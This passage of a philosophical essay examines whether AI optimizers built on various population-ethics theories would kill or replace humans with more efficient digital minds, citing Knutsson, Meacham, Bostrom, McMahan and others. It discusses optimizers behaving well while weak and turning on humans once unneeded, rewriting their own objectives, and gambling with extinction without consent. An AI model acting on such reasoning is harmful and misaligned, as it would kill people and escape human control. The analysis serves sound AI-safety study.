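An obvious repair is to cap the welfare each individual can contribute at the best human level. Hong replies that the optimizer would still replace one human with ten beings at the cap. With a cap of 80 in our example, keeping the person scores 80 and A scores 40 + (10 × 80) = 840. The cap removes most of the rich minds' advantage but doesn't affect the tiny minds, which have only 1 unit each, so B still scores 50,040. The cap mainly gives the optimizer a reason to make more minds and smaller ones.

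A cap does better when combined with the average view. The person alone averages 80, while in A the average is 840 ÷ 11, or about 76, so the optimizer would keep the person. But this works only because the example starts with someone already at the cap. Against a large background population, A would be an improvement whenever the background average was below 76. The rule would therefore protect people only in a world where nearly everyone already had the best life a human can have.

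### If only suffering counts

Under negative utilitarianism, agents should minimize suffering, and happiness has no weight. A negative utilitarian optimizer would therefore have no reason to fill the universe with blissful minds. Suppose the person's remaining 40 units are 45 units of happiness minus 5 of suffering. Keeping the person scores −5, and a painless death with no successor scores 0. A matches that score only if none of the ten new minds ever suffers. The optimizer would kill the person and would gain nothing by creating anyone.

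This has been the standard objection to negative utilitarianism since R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958. Knutsson discusses an extreme version in which the world has become a paradise, except that some mild and brief suffering would occur if it continued. The theory implies that it would be right to kill everyone in that world instantly and painlessly.

Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians are in no position to object, since their theory implies that killing everyone would be right in Suboptimal Earth and Suboptimal Paradise. In some cases, only their theory implies this. Suppose each rich mind had 4,100 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. If the only options were A and keeping the person, a traditional utilitarian would choose A, but a negative utilitarian would not, because that would replace 5 units of suffering with 1,000.

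He also argues that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples are putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting someone who is about to murder people, and killing in war to prevent more violence. Killing to create extra happiness has no such precedent. This seems right, but the victims in his examples are suffering badly or threatening others, unlike the inhabitants of a paradise with a little suffering.

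Knutsson's comparison succeeds against anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism for this reason while accepting the traditional kind. But an optimizer with the traditional objective would kill existing people only if the exchange ratio were above 1 or if their future lives would contain more suffering than happiness. An optimizer with the negative objective would kill them if doing so would avoid some suffering, even if no one had ever thought of building a digital mind.

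(Knutsson himself doubts that any experience is better than neutral. If he is right, the two theories coincide.)

A milder view gives happiness weight but holds that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. Mogensen shows that this view follows from two plausible claims, given some background assumptions. The first claim is that some number of lives of unrelieved torture is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. He assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that beings unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

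The first step is to strengthen the claim about torture. If one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad ones, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the claim. The same holds for any number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Since enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any population of happy people, one tortured life would outweigh it too.

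Future generations will almost certainly include someone whose life is that bad, so it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody else were ever born. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and regards it as a reason to reconsider the premises. He adds that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. But an optimizer acts on its ranking. If it could build happy minds that were incapable of agony, its best option under these premises might be to end human reproduction and create those minds instead, because it couldn't guarantee human children the same safety.

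### Do the usual defenses work for an optimizer?

Utilitarians have long had to respond to cases in which their theory seems to permit murder, such as a doctor who kills one patient and uses her organs to save five others. Knutsson examines whether their responses also work when everyone is killed.

One answer, which Knutsson traces to T. L. S. Sprigge and R. M. Hare, is that killing would hardly ever be the best act in real life. A plot to replace humanity would probably fail, and a failed attempt could destroy the future it was meant to improve. He thinks that even a traditional utilitarian who expected AI to produce vast amounts of welfare would probably do best to develop it carefully and peacefully. These are reasons for caution only while a plan might fail, so they give an optimizer no reason to keep people alive once that risk has passed.

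Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, object to Sebo's use of similar considerations, complaining that he follows his principles almost to radical conclusions, then backs away on practical grounds that could change. They imagine a world in which humans live mainly to serve others, perhaps wearing protective suits to tend an ecosystem of microbes, or working as a modest population of janitors on a planet covered in server farms. These people would be safe only while they were useful, and an optimizer would replace them if it could build janitors that needed fewer resources.

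Even if humanity's share of all resources is tiny, that doesn't protect people much either. If moving that share to other minds adds anything to total welfare, an optimizer ranks the move above leaving the share with humanity.

Another defense is that agents who respect what others care about can expect help in return and avoid making enemies. Knutsson regards this as a strong reason for utilitarians of both kinds to compromise, but it depends on the others having something to offer or threaten. An optimizer that was still weak might cooperate with humans for years, and they could infer little from its good behavior about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

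Knutsson describes a version of this defense that doesn't rely on human bargaining power. The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who reason in similar ways but have different values. On some theories of rational choice, an agent should treat its own decision as evidence about what those agents decide. If it kills everyone on its planet, it should expect more of those agents to do things it would hate. This could restrain even an agent with complete control of Earth, because it wouldn't control the rest of the universe.

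The argument requires a disputed theory of choice, a very large universe, and enough distant agents who care about beings like us. If most distant agents instead wanted as much happiness as possible, cooperating with them would count in favor of replacement. Still, the argument is the most promising of the practical defenses, since it wouldn't fail as soon as humans became powerless.

Hare's better-known defense concerns how to make decisions. People who try to calculate the best act in every case make mistakes, run out of time and tend to favor themselves. They usually do more good by adopting firm rules against killing and becoming the sort of people who wouldn't consider it. On this *indirect* form of utilitarianism, the right act is still the one with the best results, but a good person mostly doesn't calculate which act that is.

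Knutsson gives several reasons why appealing to good dispositions fails as a reply. Killing everyone could still be right under the theory, even if no well-trained person would do it. The best dispositions also depend on a person's situation, and it might be best for a president or dictator to be prepared to kill when enough welfare was at stake. And if utilitarians should ever calculate, they should probably do so when making a choice about the entire future.

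An optimizer is further still from the agents Hare had in mind. He contrasted ordinary people with an imaginary "archangel" who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and so doesn't need simple rules. The people who build a powerful machine have human weaknesses, and Hare's reasoning may give them good reason to build in a rule against killing instead of only an instruction to maximize welfare. But a machine that kept this rule even when breaking it would produce more welfare wouldn't be an optimizer with a utilitarian objective, because the rule protecting people would override the aim of maximizing welfare.

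The remaining defense accepts the verdict, and it is the only one that doesn't depend on any weakness in the agent. Sebo, who accepts the rebugnant conclusion about which beings to create, argues that we should expect some correct moral conclusions to seem implausible, because we are self-interested, favor our own species and the way things are, and can't really imagine very large numbers.

These biases probably explain part of the reaction, but the reaction remains when we remove them. Killing a paradise full of aliens to make room for slightly happier aliens seems no better than doing it to humans, even though we have no stake in the aliens' case. The objection also doesn't depend on large numbers, since, as Knutsson points out, replacement cases can involve few beings and ordinary levels of welfare. Killing ten contented people so that eleven equally contented people can exist still seems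 clearly wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong decline to say whether we should accept such conclusions or give up the principles behind them. A philosopher may reasonably leave that open, but anyone choosing an objective for an optimizer would have to decide beforehand, because the optimizer would act on the conclusions whether or not its designers had accepted them.

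## Counting only effects on particular people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we want people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people". An optimizer that followed this slogan would seem to have no reason to replace anyone. In our example, the ten rich minds' 40,000 units of welfare would not count, so killing the person would be a loss of 40 units.

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) describes conflicting intuitions about whether we have reason to create people who would have good lives. If we decline to create such a person, nobody is worse off, so the choice seems to have no victim and may not be wrong at all. But that person's life could contain all the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives good, and it seems odd that this gives nobody a reason to create them. Thornley thinks these intuitions cancel out, so we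 have to look at what person-affecting views imply.

### Whose gains and losses count

Person-affecting views differ in how they treat coming into existence. On a *narrow* view, such as the prior-existence view, coming into existence can't benefit anyone. McMahan gives the usual reason, that never existing can't be worse for someone because there would be no one for whom it was worse. On an *asymmetric* view, the prospect of a good life is no reason to create someone, but the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to. On a *wide* view, coming into existence with a good life is a benefit that counts.

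The table shows how much better or worse each option is than keeping the person and creating nobody. In the last column, the optimizer keeps the person and creates a being with a lifetime welfare of −50.

| | Replace with A: ten rich minds | Replace with B: 50,000 tiny minds | Keep the person and create a miserable being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-existence view | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| Asymmetric view | −40 | −40 | −50 |
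| Wide view, equal weights | 39,960 | 49,960 | −50 |

A wide view that weighs all benefits equally gives the same totals as the total view, so it requires B. McMahan accepts a wide view but not equal weights. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Each act adds 60 years of good life, yet he finds it hard to believe that the reasons for them are equally strong, so he gives extra weight to beings who already exist.

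McMahan and Singer both reject the prior-existence view because of the 0 in the last column. The view would give an optimizer no reason not to create a million miserable minds if their work would give an existing person one more pleasant afternoon.

The example mostly supports McMahan's claim that the choice between these views, rather than the theory of welfare, decides whether persons are replaceable. If friendships and unfinished projects count, the person's loss might be 400 instead of 40, but on the prior-existence view there is still no gain to offset it. On a wide view with equal weights, none of the three theories of welfare brings the exchange ratio below 1 for rich and tiny minds alike. The exception is the debit view, which counts a newcomer's satisfied desires as no gain.

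However, what a narrow optimizer does to existing people for their own sake still depends on its theory of welfare. Suppose someone badly wants to live, but their remaining years would contain more pain than pleasure. A hedonist optimizer would kill this person, while one that counted desires might well keep them alive. The optimizer would also remake people if that made them better off. If the person in our earlier example could become a rich mind with 4,000 good years and still be the same person, they would gain 3,960 units, all of which count on a narrow view because they go to an existing being.

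### The non-identity problem

On a narrow view, the woman in Parfit's case who conceives now instead of waiting three months harms no one, although she seems to have done wrong. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. It affects policies as well as parents, because almost any large policy eventually changes which people are born. Hong puts figures on Parfit's choice between conserving the environment and exploiting it:

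| | Present people | One set of future people | A different set of future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | – | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | – |

Which set of future people exists depends on whether we conserve or exploit, so the prior-existence view counts only the present people's gain of 10 from exploiting. An optimizer with this view would have to exploit, though most people think we ought to conserve.

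Philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to person-affecting views, but Thornley notes that a growing number now accept the verdict. He therefore offers a harder case. Suppose someone can create either Amy, with a welfare of 1, or Bobby, with a welfare of 100. Narrow views permit either choice. Suppose there is also a third option, in which both exist with a welfare of 10 each.

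It seems wrong to create Amy alone, because creating both Amy and Bobby is better for Amy and gives Bobby a good life too. It also seems wrong to create both at 10 when Bobby alone could have had 100. But if creating Bobby alone is the only permissible choice, then adding the option of creating both, which nobody should take, makes it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. A narrow theorist could reply that anyone who accepts creating Amy instead of Bobby might as well accept all three options. That reply is consistent, but it would permit an optimizer to give newcomers barely good lives when it could easily have made excellent ones.

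### Pairing up possible people

Some views avoid these verdicts by comparing different possible people with each other. Thornley calls these views "wide", but I call them *pairing views* here, which is less confusing because they don't count coming into existence as a benefit.

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, proposes that agents should minimize harm. A being's *peak* is the highest welfare it has in any outcome the agent could bring about, counting non-existence as 0. The harm done by an outcome is the sum, for everyone who exists in it, of

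peak welfare − actual welfare.

Meacham finds the peaks by first pairing each existing being with itself across outcomes. He then pairs as many newcomers as possible, in the way that minimizes harm. Suppose a 14-year-old girl has a child with a welfare of 5, when she could have waited and had a different child with a welfare of 10. Meacham pairs the two children, so having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none.

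The table applies his rule to our example, with two options added. In one, the person has a child who lives 80 good years. In the other, the optimizer keeps the person and creates a rich mind instead of the child.

| Option | Lifetime welfare | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the person, create nobody | person 80 | 0 |
| Replace with A | person 40, ten rich minds 4,000 each | 40 |
| Keep the person, who has a child | person 80, child 80 | 3,920 |
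| Keep the person, create one rich mind | person 80, rich mind 4,000 | 0 |

Meacham's rule protects the person here but not the child. It pairs the child with a rich mind, so it counts the child's 80 good years as a shortfall of 3,920. If the only two options were having the child and replacing the person with A, the rule would even require killing the person, because that does only 40 units of harm.

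In an online discussion, Meacham considers a similar problem that doesn't require rich minds. Suppose the future could contain three people with welfare of 1, 2 and 3, the same three people with 2 each, or nobody. Each populated future involves one unit of harm, because someone in it could have been better off by 1. The empty future involves none, so it seems obligatory.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, sketches another pairing view. To compare two options, he adds up three things:

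- the effect on people who exist in both options;
- the difference in welfare between the newcomers in the smaller group and an equal number from the larger group;
- the welfare of the surplus newcomers, but only if their lives would be bad.

Replacing the person with A scores −40, because the ten minds are all surplus and have good lives. If the person would otherwise have a child, one rich mind takes the child's place in the comparison and the score becomes −40 + (4,000 − 80) = 3,880, so A is better. But keeping the person and creating one rich mind instead of the child scores higher than either option. An optimizer using either pairing view would therefore let existing people live out their lives and replace their descendants.

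Meacham and Thomas disagree about whether good lives can make up for bad ones. On Meacham's view, creating one person with a welfare of 5 and another with −5 does 5 units of harm, while creating nobody does none. The harm would still be 5 units if the happy person had a welfare of 5,000. Since any large future population will include some bad lives, an optimizer following this view would have to prevent such a population from existing.

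Thomas considers a case in which Adam has a welfare of 10 whatever happens, and we can create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, who would have a slightly bad one. Only Abel would have a complaint, which suggests that we should create nobody. Thomas finds this unconvincing. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that *require* an act and reasons that merely *justify* it. Eve's and Cain's good lives don't require us to create anyone, but they might justify creating all three.

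This permits ordinary human futures, in which most lives are good and some are not. It also lets an optimizer get around the objection to creating miserable minds. If the optimizer wanted a thousand of them to work for existing people, it might be able to justify creating them by also creating enough happy minds.

If good lives can justify creating bad ones, perhaps they can also justify making existing people worse off. In another of Thomas's cases, creating three people with good lives lowers Adam's welfare from 10 to 9. On a "hard" view this is wrong, while on a "soft" view it is permissible but not required. The view Thomas sketches is hard, and he thinks hard views are probably more popular. In our example, a soft view that doesn't limit how much existing people may lose could permit killing the person for the sake of the rich minds' 40,000 units, but could never require it.

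### Futures that can't be ranked

Hong defines a *strong* person-affecting view as one on which an outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Such views rule out his one-at-a-time swaps of humans for super-beneficiaries, but he argues that they do so by making the populations incomparable.

To see why, compare a future with 100 humans to one with 99 humans and ten super-beneficiaries, one of whom he names Super Siri. A third future is the same as the second, except that Super Siri has 100 times as much welfare. The third is better than the second, because it is better for Super Siri and worse for no one. If the first two were equally good, the third would also be better than the first, which contradicts a strong view, because nobody is better off in the third than in the first, where Super Siri doesn't exist. The first two therefore can't be equally good, and since neither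 is better, they must be incomparable.

Hong concludes that a strong view must treat any two different populations as incomparable. He cites a similar view by Ralf Bader, on which populations of different sizes are incomparable.

Views like these may not protect even the person who is already alive. If the optimizer kills the person and creates nobody, the same person exists as if it had spared them, but with 40 units instead of 80. That is clearly worse, so the killing is forbidden. If the optimizer also creates one other being, the population is different, and the outcome is incomparable with sparing the person, so the killing would be licensed.

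To choose between incomparable options, an optimizer needs a further rule, which its designers might supply without noticing. If it picks at random among the options that nothing beats, humanity's survival might depend on chance. If it breaks ties by total welfare, it will replace everyone. Sticking to a default unless another option ranks higher sounds safest, but the designers would have to define the default carefully. If the default is to do nothing, people who depend on the optimizer for food could starve.

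Incomparability can also lead an optimizer to a result that is worse by its own standard. Suppose it plans for the person to have 80 units. It switches to a plan where the person has 60 and a newcomer has 100, which isn't ranked lower because the populations differ. It then removes the newcomer from the plan and leaves the person at 60, which isn't ranked lower for the same reason. But the final plan is worse than the original. To avoid this, the optimizer would have to compare each new plan with every plan it had already given up.

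### Replacement in two steps

Narrow views have another problem, because the beings who count change over time. Suppose the optimizer can start the ten rich minds using spare resources, without making the person worse off. But running each mind for its full 4,000 years would take the resources that keep the person alive.

On the prior-existence view, creating the minds is neutral, so the optimizer may create them. Once they exist, their welfare counts as much as anyone's, so moving the person's resources to them gains 40,000 units and loses 40. The optimizer will therefore kill the person to sustain the minds, although it would never have done so to create them.

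Meacham's view has the same problem, because it pairs each being that exists at the time of the choice with itself. Once the minds have started, keeping the person alive would leave each mind 4,000 units below its peak, for a total of 40,000 units of harm. Letting the person die would cause only 40.

An optimizer that looks ahead might avoid this. Before it starts the minds, it can predict that it will later move the resources. For the beings who exist at that point, starting them leads to a loss of 40 and not starting them leads to no loss, so it won't start them. But this foresight protects the person only under two conditions:

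- The minds must not be too useful. If they would first do work worth 50 units to existing people, the optimizer would start them even though it expected to sacrifice the person later.
- Nobody else must create them. If a company starts the minds, the optimizer has to count them from then on, whatever it would have chosen itself. It would therefore have a reason to stop anyone from creating efficient digital minds in the first place.

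The designers could instead fix the list of protected beings when they switch the optimizer on. Minds created later would then never count, whoever created them and however useful they were. An optimizer that could rewrite its own objective might fix the list on its own, because adding newcomers would lead to a loss by its current standard.

A fixed list has the drawback of excluding any child born after the optimizer starts. The optimizer would protect that child only as far as people on the list wanted it to. After the last listed person died, the objective would permit anything, because every outcome would rank the same.

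Thornley describes a related problem for pairing views. In a single choice between creating Amy at welfare 1 and creating Bobby at welfare 100, these views require creating Bobby. Suppose instead that someone decides whether to create Amy, and decades later decides whether to create Bobby. If we apply a pairing view to each decision separately, they may create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, which the view forbids in a single choice. If we apply it to the whole sequence, creating Bobby is obligatory if they created Amy and optional if they didn't. What someone may do would depend on a choice made decades earlier, or on whether they acted in one step or two. An optimizer that evaluated each decision separately could reach a forbidden outcome by splitting one choice into several.

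### What happens to later generations

The prior-existence view also counts future people who will exist whatever the agent chooses. For ordinary agents, these might include many people in distant countries who will be born next year. But for an optimizer powerful enough to control every birth, there are no such people, so the view protects only those already alive.

It therefore gives the optimizer no reason to preserve humanity for the sake of future people. Thomas imagines that 10¹⁶ people might live in the future if humanity survives. A one-in-a-million chance of securing those lives is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, more than are alive today. On an asymmetric view, the good in those lives doesn't require anyone to prevent extinction, although the deaths of existing people still count against extinction.

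The optimizer has no reason to prefer new digital minds to new humans, either, but it wouldn't stay neutral if resources were scarce. Raising a child who lives 80 good years might take the resources that would give an existing person 80 more good years. The longer existing people could live, the more the optimizer would gain by preventing births and giving the resources to people already alive.

Asymmetric views give more plausible answers when future lives would be bad. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam would have to give something up so that three people with slightly bad lives are replaced by three different people with good ones. On many views, the complaints of the three people with bad lives can outweigh Adam's. Thomas concludes that many person-affecting views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives, even at some cost to present people. An optimizer could achieve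 this just as well by preventing all future births.

### Taking risks for existing people

An optimizer that counts only existing people might also take enormous risks for their sake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligent AI if only the interests of people now alive matter, leaving aside digital minds and future generations.

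Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom's formulas give the following limits for a choice between launching now and never launching. A 3% discount means counting each year of life about 3% less than the year before.

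| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with a 3% discount | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good, with a 3% discount | 72% |

In practice it may be possible to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of launching today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Without discounting, Bostrom finds that expected years of life are highest if the launch happens at

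*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

This is equivalent to waiting until the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year, *r* is about 0.051 and that threshold is about 32%. If the risk starts at 50%, an optimizer would wait almost nine years and then launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone, while at a starting risk of 30% it would launch immediately.

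One assumption makes early launch look better than it should. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean that about 200 million of the 8 billion people now alive die in the next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Using that rate in the formula lowers the limit from 32% to about 12%. The limit would rise as today's population aged, but the best delay would still be longer than the model suggests. (This doesn't affect the 97% figure, which depends only on life expectancy.)

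Bostrom adds many refinements, including risk aversion, safety tests and faster progress on safety once researchers can study the finished system. In many versions, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Giving priority to the worse off generally favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy by itself, and warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

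In a footnote, he says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose, then, that an optimizer could kill 96 of every 100 people and give the other four 1,400 years each. That would produce 5,600 years of life, compared with 4,000 if all 100 lived another 40 years. A prior-existence optimizer that added up years of life would do it, because its objective prevents it from sacrificing existing people to benefit new ones, but not to benefit other existing people.

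In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, and argues that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels old people's concern for their grandchildren, but Häggström points out that this covers only people already alive. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction by 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, a desire theory would set much lower limits on acceptable risk than a model that counts healthy years, even if only existing people matter.

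He accuses Bostrom of using the narrow focus to disown reckless conclusions. This seems a little unfair, since Bostrom clearly states the limits of the analysis, and it can be useful to study one part of ethics at a time. But an optimizer with only this objective would have nothing to weigh against it.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. An optimizer that maximized expected years of life would have no reason to ask for their agreement unless asking helped people live longer. Its designers would have to add the consent requirement as a separate rule, and the optimizer would have to obey it even when people refused a gamble that would have raised their life expectancy.

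## Priority for existing beings and rules against killing them

Narrow views protect existing people by giving newcomers' happiness no weight. A milder view counts everyone's welfare but multiplies that of existing beings by a weight, *w*. Shulman and Bostrom think that a view like this, which gives existing people extra weight but not "strict dominance", may appeal to more people than a strict person-affecting view does.

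In the running example, the person's remaining years would count as 40 × *w*, while the lives of the rich minds in A would still count as 40,000. Keeping the person is better if

40*w* > 40,000, or *w* > 1,000.

For the tiny minds in B, *w* must be above 1,250. These thresholds are simply the exchange ratios. If existing people would get *L* units of welfare from some resources and the exchange ratio is *r*, new minds would get *r* × *L*. Keeping the people is better if

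*w* × *L* > *r* × *L*, or *w* > *r*.

The weight is therefore a finite bonus rather than an absolute bar, so enough welfare elsewhere can outweigh it. It protects people only until somebody can build minds efficient enough to outweigh it. If the ratio starts at 1,000 and doubles every two years, a weight of a million, which would have looked extravagant at the start, stops protecting them after about 20 years. The optimizer would have a reason to research more efficient minds itself, since they would let it produce more welfare.

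Large weights also give strange results in ordinary cases. Suppose having a child who will live 80 good years takes a total of one month of good life from existing people, after subtracting any joy the child brings them. At a weight of 1,001, that month counts for as much as 83 years of a newcomer's life, so it would be better not to have the child. The optimizer could also create a miserable being with a lifetime welfare of −50 to give an existing person 19 more good days. Designers could avoid the second result by discounting only newcomers' happiness and giving their misery full weight.

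The weight makes no difference in conflicts between existing beings, because both sides have it. It therefore stops protecting the person once somebody else creates the rich minds, just as the prior-existence view does.

### Absolute priority

Designers could avoid choosing a number by giving existing beings absolute priority. The optimizer would do whatever was best for them, and would consider newcomers only to break ties. This would bar it from killing the person for the sake of minds that don't yet exist, whatever the exchange ratio.

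But it gives a trivial loss the same priority as a death. The optimizer would not create a billion people with 80 good years each if doing so would make one existing person's breakfast slightly worse, or had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so. Ties would be rare, because the optimizer could nearly always use a little more energy to improve some existing person's day. In practice, newcomers would count for almost nothing, as on the prior-existence view.

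A compromise would give existing beings absolute priority only against serious losses, such as losing more than a year of life. No number of new lives could then justify taking 366 days from someone, but enough of them could justify taking 364. An optimizer that judged each act separately could take 364 days from the same person more than once.

McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) raises a similar objection to every absolute moral rule, using a ban on torture as an example. The mildest act that counts as torture is only trivially worse for its victim than the harshest act that doesn't. Yet an absolute ban would forbid the first even to prevent a vast catastrophe, while the second might be permissible for that purpose. McMahan thinks it is arbitrary for such a small difference to have such a large moral effect.

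### McMahan's alternative

McMahan also gives existing beings priority, but he holds that how much they have at stake depends on their psychology. On his account, the strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and how closely the being's present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy it.

The simplest way to combine the length of a future with someone's connection to it is to multiply them. Suppose an adult's connection to the next 40 years averages 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a newborn's connection to the next 80 years averages 0.01. Then the adult's interest in living is 40 × 0.5 = 20 units, and the newborn's is 80 × 0.01 = 0.8. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why McMahan thinks infants have a much weaker interest in living than adults, despite having more years ahead of them.

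He accepts the implication that, if a late-term fetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and of low quality, there is a moral reason to replace it with a healthy one. He thinks consistency requires the same judgment about a premature infant at a similar stage of development. Many people will regard this as a strong objection to his account.

Adults are better protected. McMahan holds that reasons based on an existing being's interests are stronger than impersonal reasons to create someone, so the reason not to kill a person will almost always outweigh the reason to create one better-off person. But he admits that enough better-off people could outweigh one person's interest. In the example, the adult's interest of 20 units would need a weight above 2,000 to block A, because the discount for weak connections presumably doesn't apply to the impersonal reason to create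 the new minds.

McMahan says this is one reason he can't accept any form of utilitarianism. He suggests a mixed theory that Singer could have adopted, on which we have strong reasons to satisfy existing preferences and weaker reasons to create other kinds of value. He points out that even this theory would permit killing someone who strongly wants to live if the killing allowed some large number of well-off animals to exist.

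His solution is to add constraints against harming or killing anyone who has not made themselves *liable* to it, as an attacker might. The strength of a constraint depends on the victim's moral status, which depends on their psychological capacities. There may be no constraint against killing a fetus, and the constraint against harming a person is stronger than the one against doing the same harm to an animal that isn't self-conscious.

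McMahan doesn't think any constraint is absolute. He allows that replacing a person could be permissible in principle under extreme conditions, and suggests it may be enough if this never happens in practice. A figure from *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* can be used to estimate how much protection that gives. The paper supposes, for the sake of argument, that an agent may kill one innocent person only if this is the only way to stop others from wrongfully killing about a thousand. Suppose also that saving one life counts for as much as creating 100 lives of 80 good years each. For each person it killed, the optimizer would then have to create the equivalent of 100,000 such lives, or 8 million units of welfare. Group A offers only 40,000. However, the constraint would stop protecting people at an exchange ratio of 8,000,000 ÷ 40 = 200,000. If the ratio starts at 1,000 and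 doubles every two years, it reaches that level in about 15 years.

McMahan's reassurance seems right for human agents, who can hardly ever bring about thousands of good lives by ending one, but an optimizer with the right technology could do so routinely.

A stricter constraint on killing could ignore the benefits of creating new beings. The 2009 paper describes common sense as permitting the sacrifice of an innocent person only to prevent much greater harm to many others. Not creating the rich minds harms nobody, so on this reading no number of them could justify killing the person. That would change once the minds existed, because cutting off their resources would harm them, and preventing that harm to enough of them could justify the killing.

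### Beings with a higher status than ours

If constraints depend on moral status, humans are well protected only if no other being has a much higher status. Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-patient* for a being with superhuman moral status. A super-patient's interests count for more than a human's, even if they are no stronger. Shelly Kagan, for example, multiplies the weight of an interest by the status of the being that has it. If each rich mind in A had ten times a human's status, the new minds would outweigh the person by 10,000 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1.

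*Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* considers *supra-persons*, whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If killing one ordinary person is justified only by saving a thousand others, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would be enough. Killing one supra-person might also require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. These adjustments are tiny compared with the exchange ratios in our example. The comparison with animals is more worrying, because most people, judging by their behavior, think it permissible to kill an animal for a slightly better meal.

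The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that a moral status above personhood is possible. He argues that improving the capacities that make someone a person would produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being. People already differ greatly in these capacities, and we don't rank their moral status accordingly. McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvements, but thinks that enough of them might produce new capacities, much as self-consciousness emerged from simpler abilities in animals. He suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that humans only believe they have, or might directly experience other beings' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but finds it "too congenial to be true" that there is only one important line, with all of us above it and all animals below.

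An optimizer whose objective gave more weight to beings of higher status would have a reason to design minds with whatever features confer that status. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by Nicholas Agar that humans have moral reason to oppose the creation of posthumans who would have stronger claims than ours. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, responds that creating such beings might make ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm without making the distribution of that immunity worse overall. This may answer a general objection to enhancement, but it wouldn't protect the humans who lost some of their immunity.

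Designers who agreed with Buchanan could give every person the same status. Status would then not worsen the humans' position, but the rich minds would still have far more welfare to gain.

### Keeping what is already valuable

The views so far protect existing beings because of their interests or status. Another is that people have reason to keep valuable things simply because they already exist. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias toward keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares this with Samuel Scheffler's version and adds one of his own.

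Cohen's version covers every existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. Someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty. Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he doesn't think this shows that we should keep them. He also thinks Cohen's principle covers too much, because we have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it. An optimizer that followed Cohen's principle would protect any existing hedonium as well as people.

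On Scheffler's version, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value. Valuing something involves being attached to it, and nobody can be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. Nebel objects that we also have reason to preserve valuable things that nobody values yet, such as wilderness that no human has seen.

These reasons depend on the agent's attachments, which is a further problem if the agent is an optimizer. An optimizer that wasn't attached to humans would have no such reason to keep them, and one that had worked with digital minds for years might be more attached to those. D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* discusses a similar case from Bernard Williams, in which wise and benevolent aliens conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks we would be right to resist them, out of something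 like loyalty to humanity. But the aliens don't share that loyalty, so it gives them no reason to spare us.

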